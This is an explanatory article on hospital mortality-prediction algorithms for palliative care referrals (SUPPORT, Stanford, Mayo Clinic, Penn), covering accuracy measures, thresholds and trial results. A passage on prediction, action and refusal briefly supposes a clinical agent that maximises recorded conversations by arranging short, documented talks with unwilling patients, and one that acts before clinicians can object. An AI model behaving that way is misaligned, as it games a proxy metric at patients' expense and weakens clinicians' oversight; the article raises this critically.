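# Lessons from mortality-prediction algorithms for aligning clinical decision agents

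## What mortality predictions are and why hospitals used them

A mortality prediction model estimates from a patient's health records the chance that they will die within a set time, such as 180 days. Since the late 2010s, hospitals and cancer clinics, mostly in the United States, have used these estimates to decide which patients to offer a conversation about their wishes, a visit from a palliative care team or a place in hospice. Some models use machine learning, while others add up a simple score or check a list of diagnoses. When a patient passes a chosen threshold, the program flags them, and usually a doctor or nurse decides what to do. An AI system that took the next step itself, for instance by booking the visit or writing to the patient, would be a clinical agent. Hospitals' and clinics' experience with flags suggests what such an agent might do well or badly.

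Predicting death is the most common use of machine learning in palliative care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, 2026) found 121 studies published since 2015, of which 51 predicted death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had reached clinical use or a test in live clinical work. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, supplies an index that predicts death within a year. Various medical centers were already running it when Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) reported in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* that they knew of no independent check of its accuracy.

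### How developers build a model

Developers build mortality-prediction models from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. For *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) used the records of 26,525 adults who had visited University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics in the first half of 2016. The 559 input variables covered age, sex, counts of past diagnoses and the results of common laboratory tests. The models predicted death within 180 days of the visit, and the team identified deaths from hospital records and a federal register. About 4% of the patients died within that period. The team trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training patients and then do worse on new ones.

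The model outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the program flags a patient. To compare models, the Pennsylvania team flagged the riskiest 2% of patients. For a trial run in one clinic, it used a threshold of 30% risk, which the clinicians in the study chose partly by consensus and partly based on an earlier program.

Neither number follows from the data alone, since a threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed to work it out from the patient's own values. The patient rates two regrets from 0 to 100: missing hospice when death was in fact less than six months away, and entering hospice when it was not. The threshold is then

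threshold = 1 / (1 + regret at a missed referral / regret at an unneeded referral).

A patient who answers 50 and 25 considers a missed referral twice as bad as an unneeded one, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. A patient who considers it nine times as bad has a threshold of 10%. If both have a 20% risk of death, under this method the second patient would be referred and the first would stay in treatment. A hospital that sets one threshold for everybody decides for its patients how bad a missed referral is compared with an unneeded one.

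### Three measures of accuracy

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient who dies has a higher score than a random patient who survives. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best Pennsylvania model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.88 on the test patients. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, reached 0.86 with only 34 inputs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

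Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk die. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every risk from a well-calibrated model would make them all wrong without changing the ranking of patients, and so without changing the AUC. Calibration can also vary along the scale. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is right for risks up to 20% and too high above that. The Pennsylvania models had a similar fault. Above a predicted risk of 30%, where most flags fall, the random forest's risks were much too low and the logistic regression's were generally too high.

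Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome. For the random forest it was 51%, so about half of the flagged patients died within 180 days. The test group had 7,958 patients, and the model flagged 2% of them, or about 160 people, of whom about 80 died. But 3.4% of the unflagged patients also died, about 265 people, so the model flagged fewer than one in four of those who died. A lower threshold would identify more of them but also flag more patients who survive. Positive predictive value also depends on how common death is in the group, so a figure from a clinic with very sick patients will not apply to one with healthier patients.

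### Why care near the end of life comes late

Palliative care treats symptoms and distress to try to improve quality of life, and patients can have it alongside treatment of the disease itself. Zaidi cites an estimate that 75% of people nearing the end of life could benefit from it, though only a minority receive it. Hospice is comfort-focused care for people near death who have mostly stopped treatment of the disease. Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older people, requires a life expectancy of six months or less for hospice, so a doctor who refers a patient has to make a prediction with or without an algorithm.

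Ideally, clinicians and patients talk before either kind of care begins. Advance care planning means discussing and recording what care a patient would want if they became sicker. A serious illness conversation is a structured form of it. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes these as conversations in which clinicians, patients and families explore the patient's goals, priorities and understanding of the prognosis. Most patients with cancer die without any such discussion on record.

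One explanation is that doctors expect their patients to live longer than they do. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five Chicago hospice programs and asked how long each patient would live. Of 468 predictions, 20% were within a third of the actual survival time, 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, but much of that average comes from patients who died within a month, for whom an error of a few weeks makes a large ratio. Doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors. Half of the patients died within 24 days, whereas doctors in an earlier survey had said the ideal hospice stay was three months.

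Later evidence suggests that clinicians' optimism is less uniform. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies and found that clinicians picked the right survival category 23% to 78% of the time, with no profession reliably better than another. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) checked the prognoses in 98,187 London palliative care records. Clinicians overestimated survival in 23% of cases and underestimated it in 15%. They were right 74% of the time when they predicted "days" and 83% when they predicted a year or more, but only 32% when they predicted "weeks" or "months", the range in which a hospice referral or a conversation about treatment can help most.

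A model can do better than this, within limits. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (2022), Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues asked 74 oncologists and other cancer clinicians at City of Hope, a cancer center in California, whether they would be surprised if a patient died within three months. They also ran a machine learning model on the same patients without showing the clinicians its predictions. The model's AUC was 0.81 and the clinicians' was 0.60. This comparison favors the model, because a yes-or-no answer cannot rank patients finely. In a fairer test, with the model's threshold set to catch the same share of deaths as the clinicians, about 30%, the model's positive predictive value was 60%, against 35% for the clinicians. Much of this advantage came from patients very close to death, though. When the researchers left out visits in the last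 36 days of life, the model and the clinicians performed about equally well.

Better estimates would not by themselves lead doctors to share them with patients. *Prognostic disclosure to patients with cancer near the end of life* (2001) reports what doctors in five Chicago hospices said they would tell patients who insisted on an estimate. The doctors would give their actual estimate in only 37% of cases. They would give no estimate in 23% of cases and a different one, usually more optimistic, in 40%.

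Many patients do not want the subject raised either. According to *Dying patients may not want to discuss treatment*, fewer than a quarter of 1,832 patients in hospital with life-threatening illness had talked with their doctors about resuscitation, and 58% of the rest did not want to. Relias Media's *Half of dying patients refuse to talk about it* adds that a quarter of the patients who did not want the discussion did not want life-sustaining treatment, so their silence did not mean that they wanted everything done.

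### The SUPPORT trial

Those patients were in SUPPORT, a US study of seriously ill people's prognoses and treatment preferences, which gave doctors model-based forecasts a generation before hospitals adopted machine learning. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes a conventional statistical model that predicted survival over 180 days from diagnosis, age, days already spent in the hospital, the presence of cancer, neurologic function and 11 physiologic measurements. The model's AUC in new patients was 0.78.

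*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, published by Connors, Dawson and colleagues in 1995, describes a study that began by observing care in five US teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care. A controlled trial with 4,804 patients followed. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of their patients' chances of survival, along with forecasts of disability and of the results of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse also met patients, families and staff to draw out preferences, explain likely outcomes and encourage planning.

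The intervention changed almost nothing. Forty percent of patients in the intervention group discussed resuscitation with their doctors, against 37% in the control group. There was no improvement in the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, the time patients spent in intensive care or in a coma before death, the pain they reported or the amount hospitals spent on them. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to improving, but the result was compatible with no effect. According to the geriatrics and palliative care blog GeriPal (2010), the project cost $29 million.

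Poor delivery does not explain the result. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the prognostic reports reached the care team on time in 83% of cases. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient, though only 3.5 with the physicians. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten explanations from critics, including that the nurses were too easy to ignore and that the whole approach was too polite, and judged each inadequate. They were defending their own trial, but they urged readers to rethink the assumptions behind it.

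Two features of the design still seem important. First, the model was no better than the doctors at ranking patients and only slightly better calibrated. Combining its estimates with the doctors' own raised the AUC to 0.82, so SUPPORT tested a fairly modest addition to what doctors already believed. According to a commentary on the oncology site CancerNetwork, the doctors in SUPPORT were quite accurate on average, and the patients with cancer were the ones who overestimated how long they would live. Second, the estimate did not call for any particular step. Tsalatsanis and colleagues suggest that the trial failed because nothing turned the probability into a recommendation about hospice, but they did not test this hypothesis. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the estimates, because every doctor in the intervention group had the nurse's help as well. It therefore left every later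 program with the question of whether a better prediction changes anything by itself.

### Prediction, action, refusal and outcome

Descriptions of "an AI for end-of-life care" tend not to separate four things: the prediction, the action it triggers, the person who can refuse that action, and the outcome by which the hospital or the researchers judge success. In SUPPORT, the prediction was 180-day survival, and the action was a report and a nurse's visits. A doctor could refuse by doing nothing. The investigators judged success by measures close to the patient's experience of dying, such as pain and days in intensive care.

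In 2019, Manz and colleagues tested a reminder system at the University of Pennsylvania that used predictions of death within 180 days. On the morning of an appointment, the system sent the clinician a text message asking them to consider a serious illness conversation. The clinician could cancel the message beforehand by ticking a box, or read it and carry on as usual. Success meant more conversations on record, a step that comes well before any change in how patients live or die.

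Each part can fail while the others work. An accurate prediction may pick out the wrong people, because risk of death is only a proxy for need for palliative care. When Parikh and colleagues showed clinicians their flagged patients, the clinicians considered 100 of 171 suitable for a conversation, but the predicted risk of those 100 was hardly different from that of the rest. Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to measure the prediction's accuracy. If doctors withdraw life support because of a poor forecast, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast, even though the forecast helped cause it.

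A clinical agent would act on the prediction directly, leaving less room for refusal. A mistaken flag takes up a moment of a clinician's attention, and the clinician may know something about the patient that the record does not contain. If an agent booked the palliative visit or wrote to the patient, the same mistake would reach the patient unless somebody stopped it in time. The agent's designers would have to decide who hears about the step, how long that person has to object, and whether silence counts as agreement. The outcome measure would also matter more, because it may become the objective that the agent is built to increase, whereas researchers apply it only after a trial of flags. An agent built to increase the number of recorded conversations could succeed by arranging short, well-documented talks with the many patients who would rather not have them.

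## Stanford and Mayo Clinic: a ranked list for the palliative care team

Palliative care specialists in a hospital usually see a patient only after the patient's doctor asks them to. Stanford and Mayo Clinic each built a program that ranks patients so the specialists can look for them without waiting for a request. A specialist reads the records of those near the top and decides whom to approach, and can therefore reject a prediction before the treating doctor or the patient hears about it. Stanford's program predicted death, while Mayo's predicted palliative care consultations because its developers considered death a poor guide to who needs one.

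### How Stanford defined the outcome

*Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that 7% to 8% of hospital admissions need palliative care and that fewer than half of those patients receive it. Stanford's palliative care specialists had no time to read every new patient's chart, and busy or optimistic doctors did not always refer patients to them. Need for palliative care is hard to define for a program, so the researchers had their model predict death within 12 months as a proxy.

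For each past patient, the team chose a prediction date. The model saw what the hospital knew up to that date and had to predict what happened next. For a patient who had died, the team applied four rules:

1. The date was a day on which the patient had contact with the hospital.
2. It fell between 3 and 12 months before death.
3. It fell at least 12 months after the patient's first recorded contact, so that the model had a year of history to work with.
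4. If several dates qualified, the team preferred a hospital admission, and otherwise took the earliest date.

Suppose a woman died on December 1 after clinic visits in February, June and October. October is too close to her death, so the team would use February. If she had stayed in the hospital in June, the team would use June instead. Patients with no recorded death formed the comparison group. The date chosen for each of them had to fall at least 12 months before their last contact with the hospital, so the team knew they had lived through the year.

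The team left out the last three months because palliative care takes time to set up and it considered a referral that late of little use. It set the upper limit at 12 months because deaths further away are harder to predict and the specialists' time was scarce. Under these rules, only 15,713 of the 131,009 patients with a recorded death had a date that qualified.

The three-month rule applied only to the training and test data. On the ward, the program scored newly admitted patients, and nobody could exclude those with only weeks to live because their dates of death were not yet known. The published accuracy does not cover this group.

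### What accuracy the team reported

For each patient, the program counted the codes for diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits in the year before the prediction date. It kept separate counts for the last 30 days and three earlier periods so that recent events could carry more weight. These counts, together with age, sex, race and some summary figures, made up 13,654 inputs. A neural network with 18 hidden layers used them to estimate the probability of death.

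The model's AUC was 0.93 on test patients and 0.87 on those in the hospital on the prediction date, whom the specialists could most easily visit. At a threshold strict enough that 90% of the flagged patients died within the year, the model flagged only 34% of the patients who died.

The test was probably easier than using the model on a ward. A patient who dies 14 months after a visit looks much like one who dies after 11, and a model will often confuse them. The test included no such close cases, because no one in the comparison group had a recorded death.

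Avati and colleagues also checked whether death was a reasonable proxy. The palliative care team reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients above the strict threshold and judged all 50 suitable for referral on the prediction date, including those who lived for more than a year. This is good evidence that the top of the list contained suitable patients, but about nine in ten patients above that threshold died within the year, so few reviewers would have objected to them. The team did not review any patients with low scores, so it could not find people who needed palliative care and were not about to die.

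For one survivor, the score partly reflected how much care the patient had already received. The patient had rectal cancer that had spread to the liver, and a predicted risk of 91%. The researchers removed each code from the record in turn and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Removing the code for the spread to the liver lowered it by 13 percentage points, while removing the 19 encounters listed as scans lowered it by 22.

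### The difference between dying and needing palliative care

How soon a patient will die can be a poor guide to how much they need palliative care. A patient may be close to death with pain under control, a plan on record and a family that has talked everything through. Another may have years to live and be in constant pain. A model that predicts death perfectly would flag the first and miss the second.

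Stanford's next check did not settle how often this happens. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) describes a newer Stanford model that predicted death within 12 months of admission. During two months in 2019, an experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of newly admitted patients in random order, without seeing the model's output. For the 178 patients the team could match to the model's data, the model's AUC against the nurse's judgment was 0.86. However, the nurse was judging whether it would be surprising if the patient died within 12 months. The team took the answer as a sign that advance care planning was appropriate, since the specialists used the same question to decide on consultations. The model and the nurse therefore agreed about who might die, but that agreement is weak evidence about who needed help.

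A survey at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described in *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, addressed need more directly. Primary care doctors each received a list of up to 20 of their own patients, half of them flagged for a high risk of death within a year. The list did not show which patients were flagged. The patients had conditions such as heart failure, lung disease or dementia, or were in a program for people with complex needs. Patients with cancer were not included. The doctors judged whether a serious illness conversation was appropriate for each of 284 patients.

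| | Conversation appropriate | Not appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 123 | 22 | 145 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 83 | 139 |

The doctors agreed with 85% of the flags. Of the 22 patients whose flags they rejected, they considered 14 stable or fairly robust, and two already had palliative care. The error was larger among patients without a flag, because the doctors thought 40% of them should also have a conversation.

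That second error would matter more in practice than the table suggests, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients. If a program flagged 10 of every 100 such patients and the same percentages held, the doctors would want a conversation with eight or nine of the flagged patients and about 36 of the other 90. The program would flag fewer than one in five of the patients the doctors wanted to talk to.

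The flags also matched the doctors' judgment much less well for specialist care than for a conversation. Of the 123 flagged patients the doctors thought should have a conversation, they wanted a palliative care consultation for only 35 and a discussion of hospice for 17. In the same survey, they considered a conversation highly feasible for just 36. A flag for death within a year is therefore a weak reason to send a specialist, though it may be a fair reason for a family doctor to start a conversation.

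These figures measure the gap only roughly. Only 20 of the 66 doctors took part, they may have been the ones most interested in such conversations, and nobody asked the patients. The tool combined eight models and flagged a patient if any of them predicted a risk of 50% or more. The weakest model had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so some of the mismatch probably came from bad predictions of death rather than from the difference between death and need.

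### What Stanford did with its models later

In 2017 Stanford was piloting the first model for daily outreach to newly admitted patients, and the team planned to measure whether consultations and recorded conversations increased. Stanford's later publications describe a newer model and, eventually, flags sent to a different group of people.

The change had to do with staff time. Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days on Stanford's general medicine service, which admitted about nine patients a day. They treated the nurse's judgments as correct and compared several staffing levels with a best case in which every suitable patient the model flagged had a planning conversation. The hospital would gain just under half of the best-case benefit with time for one conversation a day, and nearly all of it with time for five.

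Patients may also leave before a conversation can take place, since more than half of the stays lasted three days or less and the team may have to wait for the family. If arranging a conversation took four days on average, the benefit would fall to 62.5% of the best case. Under more realistic assumptions, with three conversations a day, two days to arrange each one, and one in ten patients unsuitable for other reasons, such as having refused before, the benefit would be about two-thirds of the best case. Following up after discharge and reaching half of the patients missed in the hospital would raise this to 76%. At every staffing level, this follow-up added more benefit than capacity for one extra conversation a day on the ward.

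The simulation measured benefit by health spending in the six months after discharge, because an earlier trial of palliative consultations provided figures for it. By these figures, missing a suitable patient costs $8,472 and an unneeded conversation costs $3,324. Substituting these amounts for the patient's two regrets in the threshold formula of Tsalatsanis and colleagues gives a threshold of 28%. A patient's own regrets might give a very different number. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that spending does not capture the real aim, which is care that fits the patient's wishes.

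Stanford deployed the newer model in July 2020 and sent its flags to the ward teams. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a column in the electronic patient list that doctors, nurses and therapists all use. The model updated its predictions daily, and the column showed a flag without the underlying probability. The team had set the threshold to flag about a quarter of patients. In an earlier group of admitted patients, 60% of those above the threshold had died within a year. Any trained member of the ward team could start a serious illness conversation, but only doctors were to discuss prognosis.

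By January 2022 the program had flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. Stanford aimed for a documented conversation in 10% of the flagged stays, and the wards met that target. Stanford set it low because the conversations take a long time and are less urgent than other ward work. Staff therefore overrode the system in about nine in ten flagged stays by recording nothing, though some of these patients probably had conversations that nobody documented properly. The program also brought in new people, with staff other than doctors contributing to 42% of the completed conversations. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to know how many of the conversations would have happened anyway.

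Stanford also ran programs of this kind outside the wards. Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care Planning Conversations* (2023), an application for an industry award, describes programs in cancer clinics and primary care. In two cancer clinics, starting in June 2020, a separate survival model produced a weekly email listing patients likely to live two years or less. Lay "care coaches" phoned these patients to discuss their goals, and doctors were supposed to document the prognosis. In the pilot group, 25.1% of patients completed advance care planning, compared with 3.7% across Stanford's cancer services. The comparison was not randomized, and the coaches may explain much of the difference. An earlier version with coaches but no model had also increased the number of recorded conversations, although the doctors had not kept doing their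 part. Even with the model, among patients whose prognosis a doctor eventually documented, the median time from the first email to that documentation was 65 days.

Stanford also compared its models with the index that Epic supplies with its record software. Gensheimer and colleagues found that a Stanford model for cancer patients had an AUC of 0.82 for death within a year, compared with 0.73 for Epic's index. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues audited the hospital model and the Epic index for fairness. A better ranking is useful, but Stanford's hospital was short of people with the time and training to talk with patients.

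### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

Mayo Clinic also kept the specialists in charge of the list, but its program, Control Tower, predicts need for palliative care during a hospital stay instead of death. In practice, this means predicting consultations. In *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling in an inpatient adult population*, Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021) call death a "substandard" proxy because many patients at risk of dying do not need palliative care and many at low risk would benefit from it.

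Mayo used past consultations instead of death as the outcome to predict. Consultations are closer to the decision the specialists have to make, but they are also a proxy, because they took place only when a doctor asked for one. If doctors asked late, or never thought of palliative care for patients with heart failure, a model trained on their requests would reproduce the same delays and omissions. Death is only partly relevant to the specialists' decision, but it doesn't depend on what doctors believe about palliative care.

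Control Tower gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and in the trial a score of 7 was enough to make a patient eligible. Every weekday an operator went through the ranked list and removed patients who were already in palliative or hospice care or were due to go home within 24 hours. The operator then emailed the palliative care team a list of the top 12 remaining patients, which was as many as the team could handle, and the factors behind each score. A specialist assessed each patient and recorded whether they agreed with the program. If they did, the palliative care team contacted the treating doctors and suggested a referral. The operator, the specialist and the treating doctor could each stop the process before it reached the patient.

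### The hospital trial

Mayo tested Control Tower in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of nursing units switch to the new method at randomly assigned times until all use it. Twelve units in two hospitals took part between August 2019 and November 2020. The operator and the specialists screened patients from all units, but they contacted the treating doctors only in units that had already switched.

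*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, 2023) reports on 2,544 patients, 1,212 in the Control Tower group and 1,332 in usual care, and analyzes 1,717 of them. The rate of palliative care consultations was 1.44 times as high with Control Tower as with usual care (95% interval 1.11 to 1.92), so the tool probably increased consultations, though the increase could be small or large. The pandemic began halfway through the study, while more units were switching to the tool. The planned analysis adjusted for changes over time, but it would have been hard to adjust fully for a disruption of that size.

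The odds of returning to the hospital were also lower with Control Tower, by 25% within 60 days and 28% within 90 days. Wilson and colleagues called this evidence exploratory. The protocol had named readmission within 30 days as an outcome, not within 60 or 90, and researchers who can choose among several periods are more likely to find an effect by chance. Fewer readmissions may also reflect better care at home for some patients, while others may have entered hospice or died.

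The main result concerns consultations, which are a step in care. The protocol planned to collect no patient information beyond medical and billing records, so the trial could not show whether patients had less pain or received the care they wanted.

### The primary care trial

Mayo then tried the same approach on patients living at home. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The model learned from the records of 116,108 patients, who had only 571 palliative care consultations among them. Its concordance in cross-validation was 0.96. Concordance is a measure like the AUC that also accounts for when events happen.

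Each week the program showed two palliative care specialists the 40 patients with the highest scores. The specialists could accept a patient, exclude them or "snooze" them, which took them off the list for a set time. A long snooze lasted 90 days and suited patients whose symptoms were under control or who had recently discussed their goals. A short snooze, used for example when a patient was in the hospital, lasted two weeks in the protocol and one week in the published results. When the specialists accepted a patient whose clinic had already switched to the new method, they messaged the patient's primary care doctor, who decided whether to order a consultation.

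The trial ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its results appeared in 2026. The program scored 118,049 patients and presented 934 of them, some several times. The specialists accepted 230 at least once and snoozed 631. Counting every presentation, they accepted 18%. The model had almost perfect discrimination, yet the specialists declined most of its list. When an outcome is as rare as 571 in 116,108, even an excellent ranking puts many patients without that outcome near the top. Many snoozes were also due to timing or to needs that somebody was already meeting, and a prediction of consultations does not account for either.

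After the specialists agreed, they sent messages about 142 patients. The primary care doctors ordered consultations for 72 of them, and 37 had one before the trial ended. In a survey that 28 of 92 doctors answered, the most common reason for not referring a patient was that the patient was not interested.

The main outcome was the time until 0.1% of the population, or about 118 people, had a consultation. It was 60.9 days with the program and 71.8 days without it, and the estimated probability that the program shortened the time at all was 0.88. The evidence is stronger that the program led doctors to order consultations sooner. Orders took 42.8 days with the program and 63.9 days without it, and the probability of a reduction was above 0.99. Getting patients to the appointments was a separate problem. The time until advance care planning notes appeared in the records did not clearly change.

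### The 2026 product

In May 2026 Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical prediction software, announced a product based on this work. Like Control Tower, it shows palliative care teams a list of patients from the whole hospital, but it also gives guidance to bedside clinicians. According to the announcement, the product learns continuously from clinicians' feedback and local patients.

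The announcement cites 44% more timely referrals, and cuts of 25% and 28% in readmissions within 60 and 90 days. These figures match the hospital trial, and the announcement attributes them to an earlier version, so they are not results for the new product. The trial measured consultations rather than referrals, and its readmission figures are reductions in odds, which are larger than the matching reductions in the number of patients readmitted. If 30% of patients would otherwise have returned, 25% lower odds would mean that about 24% did, which is 19% fewer patients. The announcement also mentions improved quality of life, which the trial's protocol did not list as an outcome. Mayo Clinic discloses a financial interest in the technology.

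### What specialist screening catches and what it misses

Without the two specialists in the primary care trial, the program would have sent the other doctors 40 recommendations a week, most of which the specialists disagreed with. Heinzen and colleagues expected the specialists' filtering to prevent alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts stop reading them. They also expected doctors to respond better to a colleague than to an unfamiliar algorithm.

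A specialist's agreement did not guarantee a consultation. In a pilot in a Mayo intensive care unit in Florida between August 2024 and January 2025, an updated version of the program identified 52 patients with high scores, and a specialist considered 46 of them suitable. The intensive care doctors agreed to a consultation for 17 and turned down the other 29, giving no reason for 16 of them. With a default referral, each consultation would have gone ahead unless the doctor objected.

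Screening is also limited because a specialist can remove a patient who should not be on the list but cannot add one whom the program ranked too low. In the primary care trial, the specialists saw fewer than 1% of the patients whom the program scored. If the Brigham doctors were right about their unflagged patients, many of the rest could have benefited from a conversation.

A clinical agent that read charts itself could work much further down the list, but it would soon reach the limit that Jung and colleagues simulated, because somebody would still have to hold the conversations. If developers trained the agent on which patients the specialists accepted and snoozed, it would learn only about patients whom the first model had ranked near the top. More feedback of the same kind would not correct this, so the hospital would also have to show the specialists some patients with low scores. Stanford's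 nurse worked this way in 2019, reading charts in random order without knowing the model's predictions, but a hospital would need to ask about the patient's needs as well as the chance of death.

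## University of Pennsylvania: reminders to cancer doctors

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics sent flags straight to the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants treating the patients, with reminders to act on them. At Mayo Clinic, a specialist screened the flags first. Penn tested the reminders in two randomized trials. Clinicians recorded many more serious illness conversations in the first trial, but most flagged patients in the second still did not have one.

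### What the clinicians received

The model used gradient boosting, a kind of machine learning that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. According to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*, its AUC was 0.89, though it became less accurate during the pandemic. Every Thursday it estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. As Manz and colleagues describe, each clinician then received three things:

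1. An email gave the number of serious illness conversations the clinician had recorded in the past four weeks and compared it with colleagues' numbers. The wording depended on whether the clinician had recorded fewer or more than eight, or was among the top ten.
2. A link in the email led to a list of up to six of the clinician's patients for the coming week, chosen for having the highest predicted risk. Patients with a risk below 10% did not appear on it.
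3. On the morning of a listed patient's visit, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation. The system sent no text if the clinician had ticked an opt-out box beside the patient's name, or if the patient had had a conversation in the past two months.

The opt-out applied only to the text message. A clinician who didn't opt out would get the reminder, but the patient would have a conversation only if the clinician started one.

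Clinicians in the control group also received some encouragement. All had trained with a conversation guide at least three months before the trial. For about a year they had also received weekly emails showing how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues'. The emails continued until their clinic switched to the new system. The trial therefore compared the full package with a weaker version of one of its parts.

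### The increase in conversations

The first trial began in June 2019 with 78 clinicians at nine clinics. In its stepped-wedge design, all the clinics spent the first four weeks as controls, and then every four weeks another quarter of the clinic groups switched to the reminders. The model also scored patients during the control period, but clinicians did not see the scores, so the researchers could compare flagged patients with and without the reminders.

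In the first analysis, after the 16-week rollout, clinicians recorded conversations at 3.6% of visits by flagged patients in the control period and 15.2% with the reminders. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results through week 40, by which time the trial had included 20,506 patients. The rates were then 3.4% and 13.5%, so most of the increase had lasted. The increase appeared in every subgroup examined and was larger among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

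The reminders may not have caused the whole increase. Control visits took place earlier than visits with reminders and came disproportionately from clinics that switched late. In the 40-week data, the raw odds of a conversation at a flagged visit were 4.5 times as high with the reminders. After adjustment for clinic and time period, they were 2.6 times as high (95% interval 1.8 to 3.7). This ratio would raise the control rate of 3.4% to about 8%, rather than 13.5%. In the first analysis, however, adjustment had made no difference. The reminders very probably increased the number of conversations, but they may have doubled it rather than quadrupled it.

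The increase in conversations could also have lowered their quality. *Impact of behavioral nudges on the quality of serious illness conversations* (Li, Ferrell and colleagues) compared notes from 159 conversations before the reminders began with notes from 159 afterward, matched by clinician, and counted how many of ten topics each note covered. The two sets of notes were about equally thorough. The later notes were more likely to cover the relationship between patient and clinician and less likely to cover the family's involvement. A thorough note is only indirect evidence of a good conversation, because clinicians can fill in a template after a short talk.

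### Which patients the model flagged

The 40-week counts show how the flags performed at the 10% threshold.

| | Died by end of follow-up | Still alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 |
| Not flagged | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 |
| Total | 1,417 | 19,089 | 20,506 |

About 35% of the flagged patients died, compared with 3.4% of the others, roughly a tenfold difference. But 622 of the 1,417 deaths (44%) were among patients the model had not flagged. Unflagged patients outnumbered flagged ones eight to one, so even a low death rate among them produced many deaths. The counts run past 180 days to the end of follow-up, so they include some deaths the model was not designed to predict.

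A stricter threshold in Penn's earlier test flagged fewer than one in four of the patients who died. The trial's threshold flagged 11% of patients, including more than half of those who died, but a smaller share of its flags were correct.

By the formula of Tsalatsanis and colleagues, a 10% threshold means that missing a patient is nine times as bad as flagging one unnecessarily. That ratio is easy to defend when the flag is a text message to a doctor. If an agent had written to the flagged patients itself, about two-thirds of its letters would have gone to people who were still alive at the end of the study. Some of them would still have had good reasons to talk about their wishes, but a letter about serious illness could frighten a patient in a way that a text to a doctor would not.

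### What changed at the end of life

Manz and colleagues had data on end-of-life care for 1,188 of the patients who died. Only 231 of them made their last clinic visit before their clinic switched to the reminders, and these patients formed the control group. Hospice data covered 856 patients.

| Among patients who died | Control | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic therapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
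| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average hospice stay | 23.9 days | 25.5 days |

Only the change in systemic therapy (here, chemotherapy or a type of immunotherapy) was statistically significant. The adjusted odds of receiving it in the last 14 days of life were 75% lower with the reminders (P = .001), which would remain significant after correcting for the five outcomes tested. The unadjusted difference is much less impressive, because 24 control patients received this treatment, compared with the 17 expected at the reminder group's rate, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance. The strength of the result therefore depends on the statistical adjustment, which was based on only 24 control cases.

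An estimate that adjusts for time also has to rely mainly on the period from July to early October 2019, when some clinics had the reminders and others did not. After that, every clinic had them, so the raw comparison partly contrasts care before the pandemic with care during it.

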